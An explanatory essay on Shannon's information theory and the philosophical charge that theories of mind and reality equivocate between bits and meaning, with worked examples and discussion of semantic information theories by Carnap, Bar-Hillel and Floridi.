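# Is Everything Information? Bits, Meaning and the Charge of Pseudoscience

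## What information theory measures and what it leaves out

Information theory is the mathematics of measuring, compressing and transmitting messages. Its unit is the bit. It began in 1948 with a paper by Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories. File compression, mobile telephones, hard drives and error-correcting codes all depend on its results.

The word "information" has since spread beyond engineering. Psychologists have measured human judgement in bits, and philosophers have built theories of knowledge on the flow of information. Some physicists hold that matter is fundamentally informational, and one prominent theory of consciousness equates the amount of experience with a quantity called integrated information. Critics object that such theories start from Shannon's statistical sense of the word, which leaves out meaning, but reach conclusions that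 need the everyday sense, in which information is about something and can be true or false. Some call these theories pseudoscience. Judging this objection requires knowing exactly what Shannon measured.

### The engineering problem

In the 1940s, telephone, telegraph, radio and television each had their own engineering, and engineers spoke of the "intelligence" that their signals carried. *The Essential Message* (Guizzo, 2003), a history of information theory's origins, describes how Shannon replaced these separate approaches with a single abstract account, which applies equally to copper wires and radio beams, and to text, voice and pictures.

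In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) described the problem of communication as reproducing at one place, exactly or approximately, a message selected at another. A source selects the message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, and the signal passes through a channel, where noise may disturb it. A receiver then reconstructs the message for its destination. Shannon acknowledged that messages often have meaning, in that they refer to things or correlate with them, but wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem."

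Shannon set meaning aside for a practical reason. The designer of a telegraph line does not know which telegrams people will send, so the line has to work for every message the source might select. The design depends on the range of possible messages and how often each occurs. Shannon was therefore making a claim about what an engineer needs to know. He did not deny that messages have meaning or try to explain what meaning is.

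### Surprisal and entropy

Shannon, following the earlier Bell engineer Ralph Hartley, measured a selection among equally likely messages by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. A two-position switch has two states and three such switches have eight, but it is natural to want three switches to hold three times as much information as one. The logarithm to base 2 gives that result, since log₂ 2 = 1 and log₂ 8 = 3. The unit is the bit, short for "binary digit", a word Shannon credited to the statistician John Tukey. One bit is the uncertainty removed by learning which of two equally likely alternatives is true.

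Most sources do not select evenly. For an outcome x with probability p(x), the quantity now known as its surprisal is

s(x) = log₂ (1 / p(x)) bits.

A certain outcome has a surprisal of 0, an outcome with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal of a source, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1 / p(x)).

A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit per toss. If a coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprisal of about 0.15 bits and tails about 3.32 bits. The coin's entropy is the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. Tails is more surprising than either result of a fair coin, but it happens too rarely to offset the predictable heads. A coin with two heads has zero entropy. For any fixed number of outcomes, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely.

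Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, only this formula meets three modest requirements. It must vary continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of outcomes when they are equally likely, and give the same total when one choice is broken into successive choices. For instance, a three-way choice with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 has an entropy of about 1.46 bits. Tossing a fair coin (1 bit) and, half of the time, making a second choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 (0.92 bits) produces the same three probabilities, and the total is again 1 + 0.92/2 = 1.46 bits.

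Shannon put little weight on this proof, however, and wrote that the real justification for the definitions would lie in their implications. He borrowed the name "entropy" from statistical mechanics, which has a formula of the same form, but the case for calling H a measure of information rests on its usefulness to engineers in coding.

Shannon's own example is a source that emits four letters, independently of one another, with unequal probabilities:

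| Letter | Probability | Surprisal | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 bits | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 bits | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 bits | 111 |

The entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3, or 1.75 bits per letter. A plain code would use two binary digits for every letter. The code in the table gives shorter strings to more common letters and averages 1.75 digits per letter, exactly the entropy. It needs no gaps between letters because no letter's code is the start of another's, so the string 0110100 can only be read as ACBA. Shannon showed that, in general, a suitable code over a noiseless channel can bring the average number of binary digits per symbol as close to the entropy as one likes, and that no code that preserves the message can go below it.

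The calculation does not depend on what the letters stand for. If A means "no change" and D means "the dam has burst", swapping the two meanings leaves the entropy at 1.75 bits.

### Why more bits do not mean more meaning

English uses some letters and combinations far more than others. E is much more common than Q, TH is much more common than XP, and each word affects which words are likely to follow. Shannon illustrated this with artificial texts made from 26 letters and a space. When every symbol is equally likely, the text begins "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". When each letter depends on the two before it, pronounceable non-words appear, such as "GROCID" and "PONDENOME". When each word depends on the one before it, the text contains stretches that read like English, such as "FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER", although nobody meant anything by them.

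The random letters have the highest entropy of all these texts, log₂ 27 or about 4.75 bits per character. Shannon estimated the redundancy of ordinary English by several methods, one of which was to delete letters from a passage and see whether a reader could restore them. He put it at roughly 50%, counting only patterns that stretch over about eight letters, which leaves around 2.4 bits per character. A page of 3,000 random characters takes about 14,000 binary digits to encode, while a page of English prose that long takes about half as many with a code that exploits those patterns.

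Entropy, measured in bits, reflects how hard a text is to predict, and both sense and nonsense can be easy or hard to predict. Gibberish can have higher entropy than a meaningful text. Low entropy doesn't indicate meaning either, since a source that prints only the letter A has zero entropy and conveys nothing.

### Noise, mutual information and capacity

Now suppose the channel makes errors. It carries 1,000 yes/no symbols a second, with both answers equally likely, and flips one symbol in a hundred at random. It delivers less than 990 bits of information a second, even though about 990 symbols a second arrive correctly. Shannon explained why by imagining a line so noisy that its output is unrelated to its input. About half the symbols would still be right by chance, so counting correct symbols would give a rate of 500 bits a second, even though the receiver could do as well by tossing a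 coin without the line.

What the sum leaves out is that the recipient does not know which symbols are wrong. The right deduction is the uncertainty about the sent symbol X that remains once the received symbol Y is known. This is the conditional entropy, H(X|Y). (Shannon called it "equivocation", which has nothing to do with the logical fallacy of that name.) What is left after the deduction is the mutual information:

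I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair taken together. On the yes/no line, a received "yes" leaves a 99% chance that the sender sent yes and a 1% chance of no. The entropy of those odds is 0.081 bits, so the line delivers 0.919 bits per symbol, or 919 bits a second. On the useless line H(X|Y) is a full bit and the mutual information is zero, as it should be. Shannon wrote of the "rate of transmission"; as Nizami notes in an article on cybernetics and information theory, the label "mutual information" came later.

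The second form of the equation shows that mutual information is symmetric, meaning that the received symbols carry as many bits about the sent ones as the sent ones carry about the received. It measures only statistical dependence, not whether a message is true. If a line turns every yes into a no and every no into a yes, every answer that arrives is false, but the mutual information is still the maximum of 1 bit per symbol because anyone who knows about the reversal can undo it.

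A channel's capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

C = max I(X;Y), taken over all p(x).

For the yes/no line, equal probabilities are already the best choice, so its capacity is 0.919 bits per symbol. Shannon proved that codes exist that make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below capacity, but not at any rate above it. With simple repetition, by contrast, pushing the error rate towards zero also pushes the speed towards zero. If the sender transmits each answer three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error rate on this line falls from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000, but the line carries only a third as many answers. Shannon's proof considers a huge collection of randomly built codes and shows that their average error is tiny, so at least one good code must exist, though the proof doesn't identify it.

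### Processing and compression

A receiver can filter, decode or summarise what comes in. The data-processing inequality sets a limit on all such operations. Let X be the source, Y the signal, and Z anything computed from Y, with or without added randomness, so long as the computation has no other access to X. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof expands the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two ways. It equals I(X;Y) plus whatever Z adds once Y is known, which is nothing, because Z depends on X only through Y. It also equals I(X;Z) plus whatever Y adds once Z is known, which is never negative. Hence I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). For example, if two of the noisy yes/no lines are connected end to end, the 919 bits a second at the first output become about 860 at the second. In 1948 Shannon proved the related result that a device with finite memory and no randomness of its own never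 puts out more entropy per second than it takes in.

The data processing inequality limits the quantity of information, not its usefulness. Someone who deciphers an encrypted telegram with its key ends up with no more mutual information about the original text than the telegram and key already contained. But they can now read the text and act on it, which is a large gain in information in the everyday sense, even though it is no gain in Shannon's sense.

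Entropy is a property of a source and its probabilities, not of any single text. Shannon pointed out that a machine computing the successive digits of π is a source of zero entropy, because it can produce only one sequence. No channel is needed to transmit the digits, since a second machine could compute them at the other end. Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s, applies this idea to individual objects. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer print x and stop. A million digits of π have low complexity, since a short program generates them. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one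 string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Changing the computer alters K(x) by at most an amount that does not depend on x, and no algorithm can calculate K for every string. Kolmogorov complexity does not require probabilities, but it does not measure meaning any more than entropy does, and random strings again score highest.

### Weaver's three levels

Many readers met the theory through *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, an essay by the mathematician Warren Weaver published in the same book as Shannon's paper. Weaver (1949) sorted the problems of communication into three levels. The technical problem (level A) is how accurately symbols can be transmitted. The semantic problem (level B) is how precisely those symbols convey the intended meaning. The effectiveness problem (level C) is how far the received meaning changes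 conduct in the way the sender wanted. A newsreel could reach a Russian viewer in 1949 with perfect picture and sound, succeeding at level A, but fail at level B because it meant something quite different there from what it meant in the United States.

Weaver placed Shannon's theory at level A and warned that "information must not be confused with meaning". Two messages, one "heavily loaded with meaning" and the other pure nonsense, can be exactly equivalent in information. In Weaver's example, a sender chooses between two messages, the whole King James Bible and the word "Yes". If the sender is equally free to select either, one binary digit, or bit, is enough to record the choice. The bit describes the situation of choice and not either message, so Weaver preferred to call information a measure of freedom of choice, of what one could say rather than what one does say.

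The essay also warns against concluding that noise is beneficial. Noise makes a received signal less predictable, which raises its entropy, so in the technical sense the received signal has more information than the one sent. Weaver corrected for this by subtracting the entropy that the noise contributed, which leaves the mutual information.

Weaver then blurred this line by arguing that the theory of level A is "to a significant degree" also a theory of levels B and C. Part of the argument is sound. People convey meaning through symbols, so any limit on transmitting symbols also limits what people can convey with them. The rest is analogy. Weaver imagined adding a "semantic receiver" and "semantic noise" to Shannon's diagram, and supposed that a speaker can overload an audience's capacity, much as one can overload a channel. He gave no measure for any of these, and admitted to only a "vague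 feeling" about how information and meaning might be related. He wrote that the analysis had so cleared the air that one is "perhaps for the first time, ready for a real theory of meaning", which implies that no such theory yet existed.

### "The Bandwagon"

Soni and Goodman (2017), in *TMI*, a chapter of their Shannon biography *A Mind at Play*, recount that *Fortune* magazine introduced information theory to the general public in December 1953 by comparing it to relativity and quantum theory. Shannon had seen a draft and asked the writer to tone the comparison down, since communication theory was "not in the same league", but it stayed in. Researchers meanwhile applied the theory's vocabulary to subjects as remote as birdsong, and the label helped attract funding. John Pierce, a colleague at Bell Laboratories, judged in *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973) that most of the papers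 published on the subject through 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work.

In a December 1955 editorial, Louis de Rosa asked whether the Institute of Radio Engineers' information theory group, which he chaired, should extend its interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics or keep to communication by radio and wire. Shannon answered in March 1956 in a one-page article, "The Bandwagon".

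Shannon warned in the editorial, as quoted by Soni and Goodman, that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He thought the field's prosperity was artificial and could collapse overnight once people realised that a few exciting words like "information", "entropy" and "redundancy" do not solve all problems. The core of the theory was a branch of mathematics, a deductive system, and its results were aimed in a very specific direction that was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics or other social sciences. Shannon also told information theorists to do more research, write less exposition and raise their critical standards.

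Robert Fano, who had worked on the theory alongside Shannon, thought the name "information theory" was misleading because it suggests a theory about information, when the theory is about the transmission of information. He said Shannon agreed. According to the bibliography in Monoskop's *Information theory*, the editor of a 1953 Russian translation had gone further, replacing the word "information" in the text with "data" and putting "entropy" in quotation marks.

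Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, opposed narrowing the field. He replied in the same journal in June 1956, arguing for the general statistical concept of communication from which the theory had come. But he also criticized the fashion for the theory, objecting to making the measure of information "the single dominant idea of all".

In "The Bandwagon", Shannon wrote that he believed many of the theory's concepts would prove useful in other fields, and he called some results there already quite promising. Psychologists were by then estimating how many bits a person can take in. But establishing an application, he wrote, was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain" but slow work with hypotheses and experiments. He discussed the suggestion that a human being sometimes acts like an ideal decoder, which recovers messages from noise as well as the mathematics allows.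 No theorem can show that people do this. If they do, Shannon wrote, it is an experimental fact that researchers must test under a wide variety of conditions.

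## The charge of equivocation, premise by premise

Shannon told people who borrowed his concepts that moving words into a new field was not enough, and that they would have to do experiments. The charge of equivocation is that some theorists of mind and nature have moved only the words. Written out, the reasoning that critics object to is this:

1. System S carries n bits of information.
2. Whatever carries information has content, knowledge or experience.
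3. So S has content, knowledge or experience.

Few authors state the argument this plainly, and its two premises may be chapters apart. It is valid if "information" has one meaning throughout. A reader can check this by choosing one meaning and keeping to it.

### Holding the word to one sense

If "information" means mutual information, a researcher can measure what premise 1 describes, after specifying what the bits are about and which probabilities apply. But premise 2 then means that anything statistically dependent on something else has content, knowledge or experience, which is false.

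The neuroscientist Romain Brette gives a counterexample in *Subjective physics* (2013). A robot has two microphones, and the delay between a sound reaching one and reaching the other depends on the direction of the source. If there are eight equally likely directions, each with its own delay, the delay carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the direction. But to work out the direction, the robot must know which delay goes with which direction, and the microphone signals do not contain that knowledge. The robot has no code agreed beforehand, as two telegraph operators do with Morse. It might learn the pairing by turning towards sounds and seeing what is there. The learning would then account for its knowledge, since the signals already carried the 3 bits before the robot learned the pairing.

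The symmetry of mutual information creates a further problem. A thermometer reading carries exactly as many bits about the air temperature as the temperature carries about the reading, but the reading is about the temperature and not the other way around.

If we use the word in its everyday sense, premise 2 becomes much more plausible, at least for content, but a count of bits no longer supports premise 1. *The Relation Between Shannon Information and Semantic Information* (Weststeijn, 2022) uses the sentence "The milk is in the fridge" as an example. A reader learns where the milk is, while an information theorist asks what source produced the sentence and how likely it was. If a flatmate leaves one of sixteen equally likely notes, each has a surprisal of 4 bits, whether it mentions the milk or consists of random letters, so the 4 bits are no evidence that the note means anything.

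Even with "information" in its everyday sense, premise 2 covers less than it seems to. A railway timetable contains information about trains but doesn't know or experience anything. An argument which concludes that a brain or a computer knows something must therefore show both that the bits have content and that something knows this content.

A bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Brains carry bits, and people with brains have experiences, but the critics argue that counting the bits does not show that the experiences exist.

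### The critics

The complaint is almost as old as information theory. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, noted that communication theorists took great care to set meaning aside, but that in practice "semantically important conclusions are drawn from officially semantics-free assumptions". The two philosophers responded by building a separate theory of the content of sentences.

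In 1986 the communication scholar David Ritchie complained that Weaver proves things by homonym. The complaint fits Weaver's remarks about overloading an audience, which have little in common with Shannon's theorem about channels besides the word "capacity".

Theodore Roszak, a historian of the counterculture, published *The Cult of Information* in the same year. In Shannon's usage, he wrote, "even gibberish might be 'information' if somebody cared to transmit it" (quoted in Crawford, 2024, *What is "information"?*). Roszak was right about gibberish, as Shannon's own random letters show, but this proves only that the word is confusing, not that anyone has reasoned badly with it. According to a review, Kairos' *The Cult of Information*, his larger target was the popular analogy between a computer's data storage and human memory, and between its logical procedures and human reasoning. John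 McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, drafted a hostile review, preserved in an archive of his laboratory's files, SAILDART (1986). McCarthy agreed that talk of the "information society" was full of exaggeration, but he saw this as fads and advertising rather than a cult. He also called Roszak's account of Shannon a "fantasy", without explaining why.

Raymond Tallis, a physician and philosopher, gave the fullest account of how the slide happens. In *Why the Mind Is Not a Computer*, first published in 1994, he accuses the philosophers David Chalmers, Patricia Churchland and Daniel Dennett, among others, of careless language, according to Mind Hacks' *Why the mind is not a computer* (2008). In a passage reproduced in Science on Religion's *Is the brain a computer?* (2008), Tallis finds an "almost continuous unacknowledged vacillation" between the engineering and ordinary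 senses of "information". He argues that theorists reduce consciousness to the receipt of information, while widening "information" far beyond the engineering sense that made it respectable. If both changes go unnoticed, consciousness seems to have a scientific explanation. Tallis illustrates the difference between the two senses with the question "Do you love me?" The answer delivers at most one bit, but it may matter a great deal to the person who asked.

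The word "information" is tempting because it has both senses at once. *Facing Facts about 'Information' in Psychology* (Susswein, 2013) quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske, who observed that telecommunications and computing give the word a "tough, brittle, technical sound", yet it stays "spongy, plastic, and amorphous" enough for use in the study of meaning.

*Prefiguring Floridi's Theory of Semantic Information* (Mingers, 2013) discusses a different ambiguity. The philosopher Luciano Floridi defines semantic information as well-formed, meaningful and true data. Mingers finds "a degree of equivocation" over whether such information exists independently of anyone who receives it. In some passages, Floridi allows that the Rosetta Stone held information before anyone could read it. In others, an agent constructs information from data, as a driver does from a flashing red light and an engine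 that will not start. Mingers, who argues that his own theory anticipated Floridi's, wants information to be objective and only meaning to depend on the receiver. But both positions concern semantic information, so the equivocation is not between bits and meaning.

### Replacing the word

A simple way to check for that slide is to replace "information" with "statistical dependence" throughout and see whether the conclusion still follows. For engineering claims, it does. The data-processing inequality, for instance, is already a statement about dependence, and its proof does not involve meaning.

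Science on Religion quotes Churchland as writing in 1986 that "nervous systems are information processing machines". If "information" is replaced with its statistical meaning, the claim becomes that nervous systems are machines that take in and transform signals that depend statistically on other things. That is true, but it is also true of a telephone exchange, so anyone who wants to get from it to an account of thinking needs to explain what nervous systems do that telephone exchanges do not.

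Chalmers wrote in 1996 that "wherever there is causal interaction, there is information", and found information states even in a rock that expands and contracts. Tallis, who quotes these words in *Perception as a Controlled Hallucination*, replies that if information is everywhere, calling the brain an information processor does nothing to explain consciousness. Replacing "information" with "statistical dependence" doesn't quite work here, because Chalmers seems to mean the range of possible states and their structure, not their probabilities, a complaint by the philosopher William Harms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites in *Semantic Conceptions of Information*. A fairer paraphrase is that wherever there is causal interaction, there are states that could have been different. This is plausible for both rocks and brains, but it implies nothing about experience. Chalmers did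 not rely on the word alone, though. In the same book he proposes, openly as speculation, that information has an experiential aspect as well as a physical one. He is not equivocating, because he states this as an additional premise that readers can accept or reject.

Floridi wrote in 2008, in a passage Mingers quotes, that as far as we can tell "the ultimate nature of reality is informational". By informational objects he means clusters of differences, points where the world is not uniform, so his claim is that reality ultimately consists of structured differences. Reading "informational" as statistical dependence would hardly make sense, because dependence has to hold between things. The claim about structured differences is a substantial metaphysical thesis, but it gives no reason to think that reality consists of messages.

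As the last two cases show, the replacement has to match the author's definition. The check also finds only missing premises, so a premise the author does supply may still be false.

### Three charges that are easily confused with this one

Reification is treating a measure as a thing. A biased coin may have an entropy of 0.47 bits, but the coin doesn't contain 0.47 of anything. *Information Is Not Physical* (2026) argues against treating information as physical, partly on the ground that entropy describes a source's possible outputs, not the one that occurs. Anyone who takes the physicist John Wheeler's slogan "it from bit" to mean that matter is made of bits can be accused of reification, even if they never mention meaning.

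The charge of observer-relativity is that information exists only for someone who interprets it, much as money exists only among people who accept it. The philosopher John Searle argues this about computation, and the science journalist John Horgan raises a similar objection to Wheeler. Tallis holds that information proper requires "someone being informed", according to Metapsychology's *Why the Mind is Not a Computer*. If so, explaining consciousness in terms of information is circular, because information requires a conscious recipient. The objection applies even to an author who always uses "information" in the same sense. Mingers rejects the charge, holding that tree rings and paw prints carry information whether or not anyone looks at them.

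A theory is untestable if no observation could count against it, which bears on whether it is pseudoscience. Defining terms precisely is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a theory testable. Susswein thinks "information" in psychology has no coherent meaning, yet he credits information-processing psychologists with important contributions to scientific knowledge.

Critics can make one of these charges without making the others. Schroeder (2024), in *Theoretical Unification of the Fractured Aspects of Information*, describes the belief that defining a measure of something is enough to make it exist as "philosophical poverty". But the charge of equivocation depends on separating form from meaning, and he dismisses that separation as a myth.

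### What a defender would have to show

A defender can reply in four ways: by supplying the missing premise, defining a new notion of information, claiming only to offer a useful model, or denying that form and meaning can be separated.

The missing premise is a bridge principle, which specifies when a statistical fact gives a system content, knowledge or experience. Some neuroscientists already state one. *Time Is of the Essence* counts a pattern of neural activity as a code only if the rest of the nervous system uses it to achieve some function. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that fire when an animal sees an edge. But Lee de-Wit and colleagues, in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, point out that later stages of the brain might not use the firing of any single cell, and might instead use the pattern across many cells or the timing of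 the first spikes. The correlation with edges doesn't show which of these they use, so to show that the cells' firing meets this condition, the defender needs evidence about what the later stages respond to.

A bridge principle also has to select one content from the many that a response could have. *From baconian to popperian neuroscience* notes that a response to a blue circle might represent its colour, its size or the time at which it appeared. If an experimenter shows only blue circles and red squares, any response carries exactly as many bits about colour as about shape, and only further tests, such as showing a blue square, can separate the two. The principle must not assume meaning in its own conditions, or it will fail to explain meaning. If the conclusion is about experience, a principle that yields only content is not enough.

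Dretske claimed to get a semantic notion of information by modestly extending Shannon's theory. Christopher Timpson, a philosopher of physics, replies in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* that Dretske's notion, satisfactory or not, "enjoys no licit connection with Shannon's theory". If Timpson is right, the success of telephone engineering is no evidence for Dretske's account of meaning, which needs separate support.

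Defining a new notion of information removes the ambiguity. Supporters of integrated information theory do this in *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024), which says that Shannon's theory is about messages and theirs is about meaning, defined as a structure corresponding to a conscious content. They are not equivocating if they keep to that definition. But defining a quantity as meaning does not show that it measures meaning, so they still need independent evidence that it does. Shannon's theorems also do not automatically apply to the new quantity.

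Some definitions also assume what a theory of meaning should explain. *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2026) groups symbols into classes that share a meaning. If "sofa", "couch", "film" and "movie" are equally likely, the choice of word has an entropy of 2 bits, and the choice between the two classes has 1 bit. The arithmetic is correct, but someone who already understands English had to sort the words. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* (2025) at least compares its new measure with everyday usage, in answers to questions, road signs and medical tests. A new concept that keeps the old name needs such a comparison.

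The modest reply is that "information" is part of a model, and a model can use borrowed words. The reviewer for Science on Religion, though sympathetic to Tallis, considers stretching a metaphor essential to theorising. A psychologist who treats a listener as a channel can predict how errors will increase as the number of tones to identify grows, without settling what the listener's brain cells mean. The defender then has to show that the model predicts something a simpler description would miss. The defender must also give up the literal conclusion, because a model that fits a person's errors well doesn't show that the person is a channel, just as a good traffic model based on fluid flow doesn't show that cars are a liquid.

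Schroeder's reply is the most radical. He asks whether "dog", "god" and the meaningless "ogd" contain equal amounts of information, as they do if letters occur independently and only their frequencies count. He adds that a report of how often each letter occurs in a long message would have the same entropy as the message but lose the message completely. This is unfair to Shannon, whose models of English make each letter depend on those before it, so that "ogd" is far less likely than "dog". Shannon's theory can also be used to measure what the letter count leaves out. If a receiver knows only that a word contains one D, one G and one O, there are six possible orders. If all six are equally likely, log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of uncertainty remain.

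Schroeder's positive proposal does not depend on these examples. Philosophers have struggled to explain how a word, which is a symbol, can refer to an animal, which is not. Schroeder suggests that "dog" is about the information that dogs carry, such as how they look, smell and sound. Word and object are then both informational structures, and meaning is an isomorphism, or match in form, between them. If that is right, a sufficiently rich account of form is also an account of meaning, and the two senses of "information" are parts of one subject.

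To make this work, Schroeder would have to show that matching structures yield the right meanings, but many unrelated things share a structure. A two-position switch has the same structure as a door that is open or shut, a coin that shows heads or tails, and any other pair of alternatives, but it is not about all of them. Richer structures have fewer accidental matches, though it is an open question how rich they must be to leave only one. Isomorphism is also symmetric, like mutual information, so something else must explain why the word is about the dog and the dog is not about the word. Schroeder says that a definition of information matters only once it supports a theory with testable consequences. His chapter outlines the mathematics of such a theory but does not derive a test from it.

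## Measuring what a statement says

Schroeder hopes to derive meaning from form. Carnap and Bar-Hillel had a more modest aim in 1952. They took a language whose sentences already had meanings and asked how much information each sentence conveys. Weststeijn remarks that most people would not know what amount to assign to "The milk is in the fridge". Carnap and Bar-Hillel proposed that a statement conveys more information the more possible states of the world it rules out.

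### Counting excluded states

Their running example is a census of a community with three inhabitants, which records whether each is male or female and young or old. A smaller version that records only age has three atomic sentences, p ("Ann is young"), q ("Ben is young") and r ("Cara is young"). Each can be true or false, so there are 2³ = 8 possible states of the community. The content of a sentence is, in effect, the set of states it excludes. "Ann is young" excludes the four states in which Ann is old.

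To turn this set into an amount, Carnap and Bar-Hillel gave every state a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The logical probability of a sentence s, written m(s), is the total weight of the states in which s is true. They then defined two measures:

cont(s) = 1 − m(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ m(s) bits.

With equal weights of 1/8, the census gives these values:

| Sentence | States excluded | cont | inf |
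|---|---|---|---|
| p or not p | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| p or q | 2 | 1/4 | 0.42 bits |
| p | 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| p and q | 6 | 3/4 | 2 bits |
| p and q and r | 7 | 7/8 | 3 bits |
| p and not p | 8 | 1 | infinite |

Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept both measures because neither fits every intuition. Someone who learns that Ann is young and then that Ben is young seems to learn as much the second time as the first. By inf, each sentence adds 1 bit, but by cont the first adds 1/2 and the second only 1/4. It also seems that two sentences together cannot give more information than the sum of what each gives alone. This always holds for cont, but not for inf. "Either all three are young, or Ann is old and so is at least one of the others" is true in four states, so it carries 1 bit, just like "Ann is young". But the two sentences together leave only the state in which everyone is young, so they carry 3 bits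 together, compared with a total of 2 separately.

The formula for inf has the same form as Shannon's surprisal, but it uses a different probability. Surprisal depends on how often a source sends a message, while inf depends on the total weight of the possible states that would make a sentence true. A parrot that can only say "Ann is young" is a source with zero entropy, yet the sentence has an inf of 1 bit. A string of random letters has high surprisal but no inf, because it is not a sentence of the language.

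The number of bits in a statement depends on the weights as well as the language. Carnap and Bar-Hillel pointed out that equal weights, though they look natural, rule out learning from experience. Finding that Ann and Ben are young leaves the probability that Cara is young at one half. Suppose instead that the number of young inhabitants is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. "Cara is young" still has 1 bit on its own, but once we know that Ann and Ben are young, its probability is 3/4 and it adds only 0.42 bits. The languages in the theory are also too simple to express length or mass, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the sentences of English would require infinitely many possible states.

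### Tautologies and contradictions

The values at the two ends of the table have caused the most trouble. Every truth of logic or mathematics has 0 bits, including "17 × 19 = 323". Any valid argument can be rewritten as a tautology of the form "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion", which suggests that nobody learns anything from a proof. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction. Carnap and Bar-Hillel replied that they were measuring what an ideal receiver who already knew all of logic and mathematics would learn from a sentence, and that an ordinary person could learn much more. *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*, a survey by de Medeiros (2026), describes a later answer by Marcello D'Agostino and Floridi, that a proof can be informative because extracting a conclusion from its premises takes work, sometimes an exponentially growing amount.

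At the other end, "Ann is young and Ann is not young" is true in no state, so it excludes all eight and has infinite inf. Carnap and Bar-Hillel required that a sentence's content include the content of every sentence it logically implies. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so any measure that meets this requirement must give a contradiction a value at least as high as any other sentence's. They accepted this result, writing that a self-contradictory sentence "asserts too much; it is too informative to be ..."

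Floridi's *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004) calls this the Bar-Hillel-Carnap paradox. It implies that "A triangle has four sides" has more content than "the earth has only one moon". Less probable statements seem to say more, and statements that say more seem more informative. A contradiction should therefore be the most informative statement of all, yet nobody can learn how things are from one. The problem does not arise in Shannon's theory, where the probabilities cover only messages that the source can send.

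One way out is to give up the second assumption and treat cont as a measure of how much a speaker is committed to. Someone who contradicts themselves is then committed to more than could possibly be true. Floridi considers a similar reply and rejects it, arguing that cont is supposed to measure how rich in information a statement is, and that a contradiction is not richer than a truth. But Carnap and Bar-Hillel had said explicitly that semantic information, in their sense, does not imply truth, and that its scientific value did not concern them. If cont measures commitment, its result for contradictions is odd but harmless.

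### Informativeness as closeness to the truth

Floridi's own solution is to make truth part of the definition. He compares "false information" to "false policeman", which describes someone who is not a policeman at all. He then measures how informative a statement is by its distance ϑ from the actual situation, on a scale from −1 to +1. A true and fully precise description has a distance of 0. For a false description, the distance is the proportion of its atomic sentences that are wrong, with a minus sign. For a true but vague statement, it is the proportion of possible states in which the statement is true. Floridi assigns +1 to tautologies and −1 to contradictions. Informativeness is then

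ι = 1 − ϑ².

If all three inhabitants are in fact young, the census gives:

| Statement | Distance ϑ | Informativeness ι |
|---|---|---|
| All three are young | 0 | 1 |
| Ann and Ben are young and Cara is old | −1/3 | 0.89 |
| Ann is young | +1/2 | 0.75 |
| At least one of them is young | +7/8 | 0.23 |
| Ann is young or not young | +1 | 0 |
| Ann is young and not young | −1 | 0 |

A false statement can thus score higher than a true one, which is often reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a caterer for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201" is false but more helpful than the true "there will be between 100 and 200". Floridi therefore distinguishes being informative from being information. The description that is wrong only about Cara is highly informative but not information, because it is false.

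Floridi also converts informativeness into a quantity measured in "sbits" (semantic bits). A precise, true description always has 1 sbit, whether it picks out one of two possible states or one of sixty-four. If the states have equal weights, inf is 1 bit in the first case and 6 bits in the second. So the sbit does not measure how many alternatives a statement eliminates.

### Does information have to be true?

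In *Information Without Truth*, Scarantino and Piccinini (2010) challenge Floridi's analogy with the false policeman. They point out that false testimony is still testimony, and "false information" may work the same way. They borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, in which three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full. If a distracted driver rings three times when the bus is almost empty, it is natural to say that the rings gave false information. Scarantino and Piccinini argue that cognitive scientists and computer scientists regularly use "information" in this sense.

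In 2019 the philosopher Lundgren added the case of a jury that hears two contradictory witnesses. If information must be true, the jurors cannot say which testimony is information until they have decided whom to believe. Nor could anyone classify a weather forecast as information until the weather had arrived. Lundgren also constructs a version of the liar paradox from the sentence "This is not semantic information". If the sentence is true and meets every other condition for information, it is information, which makes it false. If it is false, it is not information, which makes it true.

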